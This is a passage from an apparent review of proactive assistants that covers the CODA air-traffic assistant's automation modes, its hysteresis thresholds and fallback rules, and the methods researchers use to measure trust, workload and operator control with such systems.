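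The usefulness of help usually changes gradually over time. *FLUID* (2026) proposes a separate window for each intervention, which opens once the user has finished speaking or a need becomes apparent and lasts as long as the help would still be useful. Help given within the window receives a continuous score for its timing. The overall measure averages these scores over all necessary interventions, counting those the system missed or mistimed as zero. On its own, this measure wouldn't penalize an assistant for speaking when nobody needed it.

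Developers could avoid such scoring by training an assistant on the results of its interruptions. One paper explains why this works in mobile health but not yet elsewhere. A health app can randomly send or withhold a prompt at each decision point, then measure a validated short-term outcome, such as steps taken in the half hour after it suggests a walk. General assistants have no equivalent outcome, so there is no agreed reward for training. A proposed benchmark includes an explicit penalty for interrupting. Its automatic scoring, run over 131.5 hours of seeded labels, separated one reference policy from another, but the run did not show whether users would agree with the scores.

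### CODA's three modes

CODA, the experimental assistant for air traffic controllers, has one of the most fully specified policies for when to step in. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) sets out its rules for en-route controllers, who handle aircraft between airports. The design builds on strategies in *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)* by Marsman, Lingam and colleagues, who drew them from the literature and interviews with operational experts.

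CODA has three modes. Changing an aircraft's transponder code, the number by which radar identifies it, shows how they differ:

- **Manual (monitor and inform):** CODA may show that the code change is pending. Only the controller decides who handles it.
- **Proactive-Light (recommend and confirm):** CODA offers to take the task and waits for approval.
- **Proactive-Strong (initiate and notify, with veto):** CODA takes the task, tells the controller, and leaves a short time to cancel.

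Veyrié and colleagues chose three modes as a compromise. With more, controllers might lose track of which mode was active, and two would be too few to separate recommendations from actions. Controllers can return to Manual at any time, so CODA is partly adaptable as well as adaptive.

Some tasks stay with the controller in every mode. CODA is not allowed to detect or resolve conflicts, where aircraft are on course to come too close to each other. It also may not handle emergencies, put aircraft into holding patterns, or give any instruction meant to keep aircraft apart, and it must leave alone any flight in a suspected conflict.

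Other tasks are eligible only if they have limited consequences and no immediate effect on the distance between aircraft, and if the controller can see, interrupt and reverse them. So CODA may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but the controller handles speed changes meant to keep two aircraft apart.

Even with this distinction, CODA can miss what the controller intends. A controller may be delaying an instruction to keep options open, or waiting for a pilot to read one back, but CODA might detect only a pending task. Veyrié and colleagues expect controllers to reject or reclaim tasks in such cases, which takes some attention each time.

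### From three indices to one score

To choose a mode, CODA rates three things as low, medium or high, and converts the ratings to 1, 2 or 3:

- **Traffic:** how many aircraft there are, how dense the traffic is, and whether routes converge
- **Task load:** how many routine tasks and interactions the controller is handling
- **Mental state:** how much support the controller seems to need, judging from signs of workload, stress, fatigue and loss of vigilance

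Each index has a current level, X_c, and a predicted level, X_p. CODA combines them with weights w_c and w_p that add up to 1:

S = w_c X_c + w_p X_p

A higher w_p makes CODA respond earlier but depend more on its forecasts. The overall score is the highest of the three results, so that two low scores can't hide a problem in the third index. For example, if both weights are 0.5, traffic that is medium now and forecast to be high soon scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. Task load that stays medium scores 2, and a mental-state index that stays low scores 1. The overall score is then 2.5, whereas the average would be 1.83.

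It also makes the formula allow the strongest mode, Proactive-Strong, in more situations than the accompanying explanation describes. Veyrié and colleagues describe this mode as a response to high traffic and high task load when the controller has little capacity left, but the formula requires only that one index be high enough and that the mental-state estimate be reliable. A reliable estimate that the controller is fresh and alert would meet the second condition, so heavy traffic alone could trigger Proactive-Strong.

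Unlike Horvitz's rule, the score measures only how much the controller might gain from help and has no term for the disruption caused by interrupting. A heavy task load always increases the score, although notifications may be most disruptive then. CODA addresses this disruption elsewhere in its design, through brief messages and limits on how often the mode changes.

Three indices, each rated at one of three levels in two time frames, give 3⁶ = 729 combinations, too many for controllers to learn or safety analysts to review one by one. Veyrié and colleagues therefore trained a small decision tree that recommends more automation, less, or no change after at most four questions. In this specification, engineers use the tree to inspect the policy, while the thresholds determine the mode during work. To tune the policy, the designers collected 215 judgments from project partners, students and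 expert controllers about what CODA should do in particular situations.

### Why separate thresholds prevent flickering

If CODA switched modes at a single score, small changes in traffic could make it switch back and forth every minute. It therefore uses a higher threshold for moving up to a mode than for moving back down, a technique called hysteresis. Proactive-Light and Proactive-Strong each have their own pair of thresholds.

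In this example with invented numbers, both weights are 0.5 and only traffic varies. The simple design uses Proactive-Light whenever the score is at least 2 and Manual otherwise. The other design also switches to Proactive-Light when the score reaches 2, but it returns to Manual only when the score falls to 1.

| Time | Traffic now | Traffic predicted | Score | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
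| 14:00 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Manual | Manual |
| 14:01 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Manual | Manual |
| 14:02 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | Light | Light |
| 14:03 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | Manual | Light |
| 14:04 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | Light | Light |
| 14:05 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | Manual | Light |
| 14:06 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | Light | Light |
| 14:07 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Manual | Manual |

Over seven minutes, the simple design changes mode six times and the design with two thresholds changes mode twice. Between 14:02 and 14:06, traffic stays at medium while the forecast fluctuates between low and medium, perhaps because of a single aircraft.

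CODA also requires the score to stay past a threshold for a minimum period, called a dwell time, before the mode changes. The dwell time for moving down is at least as long as the one for moving up. Dwell times filter out brief spikes, including those large enough to cross both thresholds. They don't help when the score drifts slowly, for example spending five minutes above a single threshold and then five below it. Separate thresholds can handle that case.

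Both have drawbacks. A two-minute dwell time delays help by two minutes, which loses some of the advantage of forecasting. With two thresholds, the same score can occur in different modes. In the table, a score of 1.5 goes with Manual at 14:01 and Proactive-Light at 14:03. Controllers can't work out the mode from the traffic alone, so the interface must always show it, as CODA's does.

### When the mental-state estimate is unreliable

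Each mental-state estimate comes with a confidence value. If confidence is too low or the estimate is missing, CODA ignores the mental-state index and uses the higher of the traffic and task-load scores. In either case, it also cannot enter Proactive-Strong mode, and it leaves that mode if it is already there.

Veyrié and colleagues do not make clear how much further CODA reduces its involvement. Their description of the fallback allows either Proactive-Light or Manual, depending on the safety policy, but in their list of mode changes, CODA switches from Proactive-Light to Manual whenever the estimate becomes unavailable or unreliable.

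The difference could matter if a sensor slips during a traffic peak. The first version can keep recommending tasks to take over, while the second stops even though traffic and task load still justify the help. The first version seems better, since the controller approves every recommendation anyway.

Unreliable estimates are likely enough to justify a careful fallback. Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge that heart rate and similar signals respond to many things besides mental state, and that studies disagree about some of the effects. The confidence value must also be accurate, because the fallback never starts if the software misjudges a tired controller's state but assigns high confidence to its estimate.

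### What controllers asked for

The designers held three workshops in Toulouse between November 2023 and October 2024. Eight instructors with more than 15 years' experience as controllers took part, along with three student controllers and two engineering students. The third workshop produced most of the specific demands, but only two controllers attended it. Their comments are useful for finding flaws in a design but much less so for setting exact numbers.

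One flaw in Proactive-Strong was its five-second veto window. The controllers called this much too short and suggested 10 or, preferably, 15 seconds. A controller who is talking to a pilot when the notice appears could easily miss the window. The controllers also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before CODA had started on it. In response, the designers required a longer or adjustable window and a right to reclaim the task until a defined point. After that point, the controller has to correct any mistake through normal procedures.

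The controllers also wanted advance notice of mode changes. They plan about five minutes ahead and asked for a display covering five to six minutes of the past and future. They already found three minutes uncomfortable. A longer preview suits their planning, but it requires predictions of traffic, tasks and mental state that stay accurate for that long.

The controllers were wary of too much information. They thought a simple "FATIGUE" alert about their own mental state was enough, with details available on request, and suggested alerting a supervisor if a controller was overloaded or exhausted. They also wanted a symbol on the radar screen next to anything CODA had changed. The designers limited explanations to answering practical questions, such as what has changed, why now, and what will happen if the controller does nothing.

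The controllers' most basic demand was that CODA save time, and they didn't want to spend that time checking its work. They recommended training and a demonstration in five to ten minutes of heavy traffic. They also advised using CODA in moderation so that controllers would keep their skills.

### The March 2025 simulation

Four controllers tried a CODA prototype in Madrid from March 17 to 21, 2025, according to Bonelli's project slides in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (2025). They handled simulated traffic and spoke by radio to people playing pilots. Traffic built up gradually in one scenario, declined in another, and had two sudden peaks in a third. CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025) lists as limitations the short scenarios and an interface that differed from real control systems.

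The prototype was much simpler than the policy that Veyrié and colleagues describe. For technical reasons, it allocated whole flights instead of individual tasks and had two levels of autonomy instead of three modes. At the low level, the controller approved each proposal to hand over a flight. At the high level, CODA assigned selected flights to the AI automatically and the controller could take them back. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether the three modes or the rules for eligible tasks work.

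Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness and less stress and fatigue. Conflicts decreased during peak traffic and efficiency rose slightly, but there was no measurable effect on cost or on how much traffic the sector handled. Predictions of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well. Predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time, which is a problem for an assistant meant to act on them in advance.

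The slides report no significant change in mental workload, but a study of only four controllers can't rule out a real effect. If each controller supplies one comparison, a standard paired test reaches significance only when the average change is at least about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. The small sample also weakens the evidence for the favorable findings, and the slides give no figures for them.

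The project's own announcement in July 2025 was more positive. It reported "improvements in workload, stress, and fatigue" and cited the project's final validation report, deliverable D6.3 (CODA, 2025). According to the announcement, D6.3 covers a concept workshop, a small real-time simulation and an exercise with controllers, and these activities confirmed that an assistant can feasibly use predictions of controllers' mental states. The announcement places the concept at the second of nine levels of technological readiness, a very early stage. CODA's *Technical results accomplished* (2025) reported in November that the project had submitted D6.3 for the second time.

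The July notice and the slides could both be right, because workload may have improved in one of the other activities. But the notice gives no figures and doesn't identify the activity, so it isn't good evidence that CODA reduced workload. For the March trial, the slides' specific finding of no significant change is better evidence.

Bonelli offers two explanations for the lack of change. The controllers were still learning the system, and they had to monitor the aircraft that the AI was managing. Practice may solve the first problem. The second affects when the assistant should step in, because needed help is worth less if the user has to supervise it. If monitoring reduces B from 4 to 2 while C stays at 1, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.33, and the assistant should step in less often.

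## How is trust in an assistant measured?

How closely people monitor an assistant depends partly on how much they trust it. But trust is an attitude and monitoring is a behavior, so researchers need a separate measure for each. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that researchers still build on, describes how the attitude leads to behavior. A grid operator who believes that an assistant's forecasts are usually right comes to trust it, and therefore intends to follow its next switching proposal. The operator relies on the assistant by accepting that proposal.

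Operators who trust automation and intend to use it often don't. They may lack the time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Their workload and confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use it.

Checking whether trust is calibrated requires a third measurement, of how well the system performs. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust as trust that falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty showed overtrust when they relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators showed distrust when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust should also change when capability changes, which Lee and See call resolution. An operator who trusts an assistant equally at 95 and 60 percent accuracy has poor resolution.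 A higher trust score is therefore not always better. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (2022) makes the same point about explanations, which developers often add simply to increase trust.

### The most common questionnaire

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire. Users rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12.

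The average score can hide mixed feelings. A user who answers 4 to everything scores 4.0, and one who answers 5 to everything scores about 4.2, although the second user reports both more trust and more distrust. Someone might both trust and distrust an assistant that gives good advice but sometimes acts without asking. Scoring trust and distrust separately shows the difference between these two users.

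HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review of Jian and colleagues' trust questionnaire, finds that it meets only 6 of 13 guidelines for developing a scale. Jian and colleagues didn't define trust or report tests of reliability and validity. They also tested single words, then turned these into statements without explaining how.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) filled some of these gaps by asking 270 Americans to read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed well or badly. Average trust was 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the systems that performed well. Trust scores also strongly predicted whether people said they would use the system. But the participants only read about the systems, so the results don't show that the questionnaire predicts behavior.

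Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that the original questionnaire also skews answers toward positive ratings (*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*). This makes an average of 5 hard to interpret on its own. Comparing two versions of an assistant is safer, provided the bias affects both equally.

Many researchers write their own questions instead, but Kohn et al. (2021) call newcomers' use of unvalidated measures troubling. Results from such questions are also hard to compare between studies.

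### What controllers thought of trust scores

Madsen and Gregor, also in 2000, divided trust in computers into five constructs and wrote five items for each. Perceived reliability, technical competence and understandability concern what users think of the system, while faith and personal attachment concern how they feel about it. Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a summary of the scale, describes these feelings as the strongest indicators of trust but notes that nobody had reported a full validation.

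Eurocontrol drew on these constructs for a questionnaire for air traffic controllers, the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI). *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Goillau, Kelly and colleagues, 2003) describes its development. Controllers mark their overall trust from 0 to 100 percent before and after a day of simulated traffic. They also rate the automated tool from −5 to +5 on reliability, accuracy, understanding, faith, liking, familiarity and robustness, and rank these seven factors by importance. They then rate their trust in the tool, the simulator, their colleagues, pilots and themselves, each from 0 to 100 percent.

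Goillau and colleagues tried SATI with 24 controllers in late 2000, four in one simulation and 20 in another. Many of the controllers objected to the percentage scale. They explained that they either trusted a tool or didn't, that only their confidence varied, and that a "57% trust level" meant nothing to them. In a follow-up questionnaire for the group of 20, 78 percent agreed that they either trusted automation or did not, and 78 percent agreed that they had various degrees of confidence in it.

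These views can both be right if confidence varies continuously but a controller starts using a tool only above some threshold. If that threshold is 70 percent, a rise in confidence from 40 to 60 percent might not affect use, while a rise from 69 to 71 would lead the controller to start using the tool. An average trust score wouldn't show how many controllers had crossed their thresholds.

Two former controllers also rejected the item on faith, which asks how much the user believes the system in unknown situations, because they saw no place for faith in the unknown in air traffic control. Goillau and colleagues replaced it with an item on usefulness in a revised version of SATI, which they had not yet tested. They had also been unable to compare SATI scores with how often controllers used the tools. Scores were low when the simulation worked badly, which is encouraging but doesn't show that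 SATI predicts use.

### Items for an assistant that acts unasked

Some items from these questionnaires suit proactive assistants better than others.

| Item | Source | Suitability for an assistant that acts unasked |
|---|---|---|
| "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output" | Jian and colleagues | Good, because it covers what the system does on its own |
| "The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome" | Jian and colleagues | Good for actions, less relevant to warnings |
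| "The system is reliable" | Jian and colleagues | Unclear, since users may think of accuracy, timing or both |
| Understanding the tool's behavior and displayed intent | SATI | Good, especially if the tool announces actions |
| Reliability as the percentage of time the tool is operational | SATI | Poor, because a tool that interrupts all day could get top marks |
| Liking to use the tool | SATI | Poor, because it fits a tool that waits for someone to use it |

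None of these items measures timing on its own. Goillau and colleagues' glossary includes confidence in the machine's "decision on when and how to intervene", but SATI's seven factors do not. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee propose criteria that come closer to covering timing. For example, a machine should notice when its user misses a relevant signal and be proactive in a way that suits the situation. They knew of no instrument for rating these qualities and were developing one.

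Until one exists, a researcher could add a few statements to an established questionnaire, such as "The assistant speaks up at the right moments" and "If the assistant is silent, I assume that nothing is wrong". Scoring the added statements separately would keep the main score comparable with scores from other studies.

### What behavior can show

Acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that a user follows, is easy to record but a poor way to compare passive and proactive assistance. Suppose an operator asks a passive assistant for 20 proposals and accepts 18, or 90 percent. A proactive version offers 100 proposals, and the operator accepts 40. The acceptance rate falls to 40 percent, even though the operator follows more than twice as much advice. The rate can fall because a proactive assistant also offers advice that users don't need.

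The time an operator takes to accept a proposal is also ambiguous. An operator who accepts within two seconds may trust the assistant or be in a hurry, and one who takes a minute may be checking the proposal or talking on the phone. It helps to record checking directly, for example by logging whether the operator ran the proposal in a simulator first. Goillau and colleagues cite experiments by Muir and Moray in which people looked at an automated subsystem less often the more reliable it was and the more they trusted it. Less checking isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because the rational strategy for a system that never fails is not to monitor it at all.

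Delegation means handing the system a task that the user could do by hand, and intervention means taking a task back. Researchers also need to observe what happens when a proactive assistant stays silent. In a simulator, they can withhold a warning about an overload and time how long the operator takes to notice the overload.

To measure calibration, researchers need to know which recommendations were right and, ideally, what the user would have done without them. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes two online experiments, each with 90 participants, that provide both kinds of information. Participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars, saw the AI's judgment and then made a final decision. The AI was right in every scenario in one experiment and in 60 percent of scenarios in the other. The first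 decision lets researchers distinguish people who changed their minds because of the AI from those who already agreed with it.

Trust measures that withhold the AI's advice until the user has decided suit passive assistance better than proactive assistance. An assistant that warns of a problem the user hasn't noticed can't wait for the user to form an opinion of it. Researchers can instead compare the assistant's users with a similar group who work through the same scenario without warnings.

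### Equal acceptance, different calibration

Suppose an assistant makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Two operators, Ana and Ben, each accept 80 of them.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Share of correct advice taken | 95% | 80% |
| Share of wrong advice refused | 80% | 20% |

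Ana and Ben each accept advice at a rate that matches the assistant's accuracy, so both look well calibrated on average. But Ben accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate. If refusing right advice counts as a mistake, Ana makes 8 mistakes and Ben makes 32. He would have made 20 by accepting everything. Some of his refusals may be harmless, though, because a grid operator can have an equally good remedy in mind.

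Ana may be better at spotting bad advice, so these shares measure appropriate reliance more directly than trust. To measure how well trust is calibrated, a researcher can ask each operator how often they expect the assistant to be right in a given situation. Suppose the assistant made half its recommendations in calm weather, where 90 percent were right, and half in storms, where 70 percent were right. If Ana expects 90 and 70 percent, her trust is calibrated. If Ben expects 80 percent in both, his estimate is right on average, but he trusts the assistant too little in calm weather and too much in storms.

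### The Army's test of trust against use

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) compared trust ratings with logged behavior in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory report 2026-01). Their participants were 17 active-duty aviators, 16 of them men, with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours.

Each aviator completed four simulator runs of about five minutes, handling four tasks at once: monitoring systems, answering communications, tracking a target and managing resources. Automation was available for every task, and an on-screen prompt appeared when performance on a task fell below a threshold. Ranes and colleagues counted switching the automation on unprompted as delegation and switching it on after a prompt as compliance. They measured reliance as the time the automation stayed on. The automation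 was 70 percent reliable in two runs and 90 percent reliable in the other two.

Before the runs, the aviators completed a six-item questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation. After each run, they completed the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues. Those with a stronger general tendency to trust reported more trust after the runs, but neither measure significantly predicted delegation, compliance or reliance.

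The task and the aviator's workload were better predictors. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 cases and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They followed prompts more often when their workload was high. Using automation for 10 percent more of the time was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher, but with no significant change in workload ratings.

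Ranes and colleagues conclude that self-reported trust isn't enough to predict whether aviators will use automation. This is a good reason not to rely on questionnaires alone, but it doesn't show that trust has no effect. With 17 people, a correlation between general trust and behavior has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The automation's reliability also made no significant difference to its use. The aviators may have found 70 percent reliability good enough, as Ranes and colleagues suggest, or five minutes may have been too short to notice the difference.

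Delegation had a larger estimated effect on sustained reliance (coefficient 0.309) than compliance did (0.193). Ranes and colleagues infer that people keep automation on for longer when they choose it themselves. This would matter a great deal for proactive assistance, but the evidence is weak. They report no test of the difference between the coefficients. In a rough calculation that treats the coefficients as independent, the difference is about 1.75 standard errors, just short of the usual 1.96 for significance.

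The aviators also chose when to delegate, and they delegated most in tasks that need continuous attention, which give them more reason to leave automation on. Prompts came only after performance had dropped, which may have left less time in the run for automation. A fairer test would randomly assign who starts the automation, keeping the task and the timing the same.

### Why one rating at the end is not enough

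Researchers usually give the 12-item questionnaire at the end of a task, because answering it earlier would interrupt the work. For proactive assistance, this timing can miss the most important event, a temporary drop in trust. Suppose an assistant interrupts an operator's phone call at 14:05 with a needless warning. The operator's trust falls from 5 to 2 on the 7-point scale, recovers to 3 by 14:30 and is back at 5 by 15:00. The trust of a colleague who isn't interrupted stays at 5 throughout. Both give a final rating of 5, although the first operator may have dismissed a correct warning at 14:20 because their trust was still low.

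A low final rating can also be misleading. In the larger SATI trial, the controllers' trust was already very low because of technical problems the week before. Without a rating from the start of the day, a researcher could easily have blamed the low trust on the tool under test.

Repeated ratings show how far trust falls after an intervention and how quickly it recovers. One controller commented that trust returns to its earlier level immediately after a failure, since all systems fail sometimes, but controllers told Goillau and colleagues that a tool would lose their trust if it missed a single simple head-on conflict. Ratings before and after each kind of failure could show whether controllers' trust changes as they expect.

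The CSIRO team developed a three-item version of the questionnaire for frequent ratings. Users rate only whether they are confident in the system, whether it is reliable and whether they can trust it. In two studies with 362 people in total, the short version distinguished good systems from bad ones and predicted intentions about as well as the full version, though participants again only read descriptions.

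Even three questions interrupt users, who may blame the assistant for the interruption. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking during natural pauses, and by asking users of a passive version at the same times. To isolate the effect of an early mistake, they could give one group a needless warning after 5 minutes and another group the same warning after 50 minutes, then compare the groups' ratings and how each group responds to the next correct warning.

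## How are workload and operator control measured?

Answering a workload questionnaire adds to a person's workload, so most researchers give it only once, after the task. They usually use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. It began as a tool for studying pilots and is now widely used. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10 percent of the 2024 papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it.

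### Six ratings and fifteen comparisons

Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on 16 experiments, ranging from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulations, in which people rated ten factors related to workload. The final questionnaire has six scales, which the manual from NASA defines roughly as follows:

- **Mental demand:** how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required
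- **Physical demand:** how much physical activity it required
- **Temporal demand:** how much time pressure the person felt
- **Performance:** how successful the person thinks they were, and how satisfied they are with the result
- **Effort:** how hard they had to work, mentally and physically, to achieve it
- **Frustration:** how insecure, discouraged, irritated or stressed they felt

A full score takes three steps:

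1. The person rates the task by marking a line for each scale. The line has 20 equal intervals, so ratings run from 0 to 100 in steps of five.
2. The person compares the scales in pairs, 15 in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight, from 0 to 5.
3. The researcher multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the results and divides by 15, the sum of the weights.

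The unweighted version, called Raw TLX, skips the comparisons and averages the six ratings.

The performance scale runs from good at 0 to poor at 100, an order that has confused some people, according to the manual. If an operator who did well means to mark 10 but marks 90 out of habit, the unweighted score rises by more than 13 points.

### One total, two kinds of work

Suppose a grid operator deals with two equally difficult overloads, one with a passive assistant and one with a proactive assistant. With the passive assistant, the operator has to find the overloaded line. The proactive assistant points out the line but interrupts a phone call. The table gives invented ratings for the two cases.

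| Scale | Weight | Passive rating | Proactive rating | Passive, weighted | Proactive, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 70 | 40 | 350 | 200 |
| Temporal demand | 4 | 60 | 60 | 240 | 240 |
| Effort | 3 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| Performance | 2 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Frustration | 1 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 15 | 240 | 240 | 820 | 700 |
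| **Score** | | **40** | **40** | **54.7** | **46.7** |

The proactive assistant lowers mental demand by 30 points and raises frustration by 30, so the unweighted score stays at 40. The weighted score falls by 8 points because this operator considers mental demand the main source of workload. If a colleague gives the same ratings but swaps the weights for mental demand and frustration, the weighted score rises by 8 points, from 41.3 to 49.3. If the two scales have equal weights, the weighted score doesn't change.

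Researchers have long disagreed about whether the NASA-TLX weights are worth collecting. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the weighted and unweighted scores. The unweighted score was more, less or equally sensitive, depending on the study.

Weighting the ratings can change the workload score considerably. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, asked seven people to complete the full questionnaire, including the weighting step, after a short task with a chart. Their average score was 65.29 with weights and 51.81 without. Ten other people completed the unweighted version. Both groups then rated the workload of the questionnaire itself. Median frustration was 70 for the full version and 40 for the unweighted one, and the median completion times were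 156 and 81 seconds. The groups were tiny, but nearly doubling the time would matter to an operator who fills in the form after every scenario.

Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) write in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* that the unweighted version is now recommended. They argue that the pairwise comparisons used to weight the scales produce an arbitrary range of weights. Someone who answers consistently gives one scale a weight of 0, which removes it from the score, and no scale can count for more than a third of the total.

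Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, reject both ways of combining the ratings and advise analysts to keep the six scales separate. This is good advice for proactive assistance, where one scale may well improve while another gets worse. But it means running six statistical tests instead of one. If the tests are independent and each has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming mental demand and frustration as their main outcomes in advance and by using a stricter threshold for significance.

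### Reading a score

A workload score of 40 means little on its own. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which scores averaged 42, and another review in which two groups of people who only waited scored 12.0 and 14.8. Hart sees no generally valid "redline" above which workload is too high. There is also evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so a ten-point difference may represent different changes in workload at different places on the scale.

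Comparing two versions of an assistant within one study avoids some of these problems if the researchers use the same form of the questionnaire throughout and report which one they used. Many don't report it. In a sample of 75 CHI papers, Babaei and colleagues found that only 16 stated whether they had used weights, and that 14 had modified the scales.

They also tested the NASA-TLX questionnaire in an online experiment in which 100 people entered text with an unfamiliar technique at two levels of difficulty. They found little evidence that its scores reflected the difference in difficulty or agreed with those from a newer workload questionnaire. Users of two assistants may therefore report similar scores even when their workloads differ.

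### Workload during the task

A rating at the end also covers a period when workload may have risen and fallen several times. People might base it on the average, the worst moment or the total amount of work, and nobody knows how much each contributes.

One alternative is Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), in which operators rate their workload from 1 to 5 every two to five minutes, according to how much spare mental capacity they have. SafeTeam's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), a guide from a European project on digital assistants in aviation, recommends ISA for measuring workload during a task.

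Suppose operators rate their workload every two minutes for ten minutes. They answer 3 every time with a passive assistant, and 2, 2, 5, 2 and 2 with a proactive one. The 5 occurs because an announcement arrives while they are on the phone. Average workload is lower with the proactive assistant, 2.6 instead of 3, but it also causes the only moment of overload, which might be when the operator makes a mistake.

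ISA doesn't show where the workload comes from, and each request for a rating adds an interruption. To avoid interrupting, researchers can replay a recording afterwards and pause it after each segment for a rating. NASA reports that this lost little information in simulations of helicopter flight and supervisory control.

A secondary task measures spare capacity without relying on operators' own ratings. For example, an operator monitoring the grid might also press a button whenever a tone sounds. If the responses become slower, the main task is probably using more capacity. But people seem to have partly separate capacities for seeing and hearing, which is why drivers can follow spoken directions more easily than written ones. Responses to a tone might therefore not show the load from a pop-up full of text. A secondary task on the screen would be more likely to show it, but would also interfere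 with the main task. Operators can also ignore the secondary task when the main one becomes urgent, or neglect the main task to keep up with the tones.

Physiological sensors provide a continuous record. Under higher workload, the time between heartbeats tends to vary less and breathing tends to speed up. Eye trackers record pupil size and where the operator is looking. The cause of a change is hard to identify because, as SafeTeam notes, higher arousal can mean stress, engagement or surprise. This is a particular problem when comparing proactive and passive help, because an unexpected message may surprise the user without adding much work. CODA's estimate of controllers' mental state has the same weakness.

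Researchers can't infer workload from performance alone. Operators often work harder when a task becomes difficult, which keeps their performance steady while their workload rises. Hart points out that boredom can make even simple vigilance tasks very demanding. An assistant that does most of the work and leaves its user to watch for errors therefore won't necessarily reduce workload.

### Control that operators can use

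Researchers can measure actual control with software logs, which record when the operator overrides a recommendation, cancels an announced action or takes back a task. The raw counts are hard to interpret because an operator may cancel few actions if the assistant is excellent, if the veto window is very short or if the operator doesn't know what the assistant is doing.

To tell these apart, researchers need to include some actions that the operator ought to cancel. Suppose an assistant announces 100 switching actions, ten of which are deliberately wrong:

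| Operator's response | Wrong actions (10) | Good actions (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels in time | 6 | 2 |
| Tries to cancel too late | 3 | 0 |
| Doesn't try to cancel | 1 | 88 |

The overall cancellation rate of 8 percent is almost uninformative, but the rows for wrong actions are much more useful. The operator recognized nine of the ten errors but stopped only six, so a longer window might prevent three more. It would help with the unrecognized error only if the operator used the extra time to check the action more carefully.

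When an operator takes back a task, researchers can similarly time how long it takes to regain control. They can also check whether the operator still has several remedies to choose from by then, because regaining control is of little use once no good remedy is left.

The hardest test of operator control is a failure of the assistant. SafeTeam describes the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which operators of automated systems take longer to work out what has failed, decide whether to intervene and find the right response. Researchers can time these steps separately. Suppose an assistant silently stops issuing warnings at 14:00, and a line is due to overload at 14:20. One operator notices the rising load at 14:05 but doesn't find a remedy until 14:18. Another notices at 14:16 and acts at 14:18. Both prevent the overload at the same time, so their total response times would not show that the first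 had trouble finding a solution and the second had trouble detecting the problem.

Researchers can also measure situation awareness directly. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, they freeze a simulation and question the operator about the grid's present and future state. This could reveal that an operator had lost track of the grid even if no failure exposed it. The technique requires a simulator that can stop at any moment and experts who can write and score the questions.

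### Control that operators feel

How much control people feel they have can differ from how much they actually have, and they may reject a system that performs well but leaves them feeling powerless. SafeTeam cites work by Inagaki and colleagues in which drivers preferred collision warnings to automatic control, even when automatic control led to better performance. According to *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, some researchers have proposed that losing the feeling of control contributes to out-of-the-loop failures.

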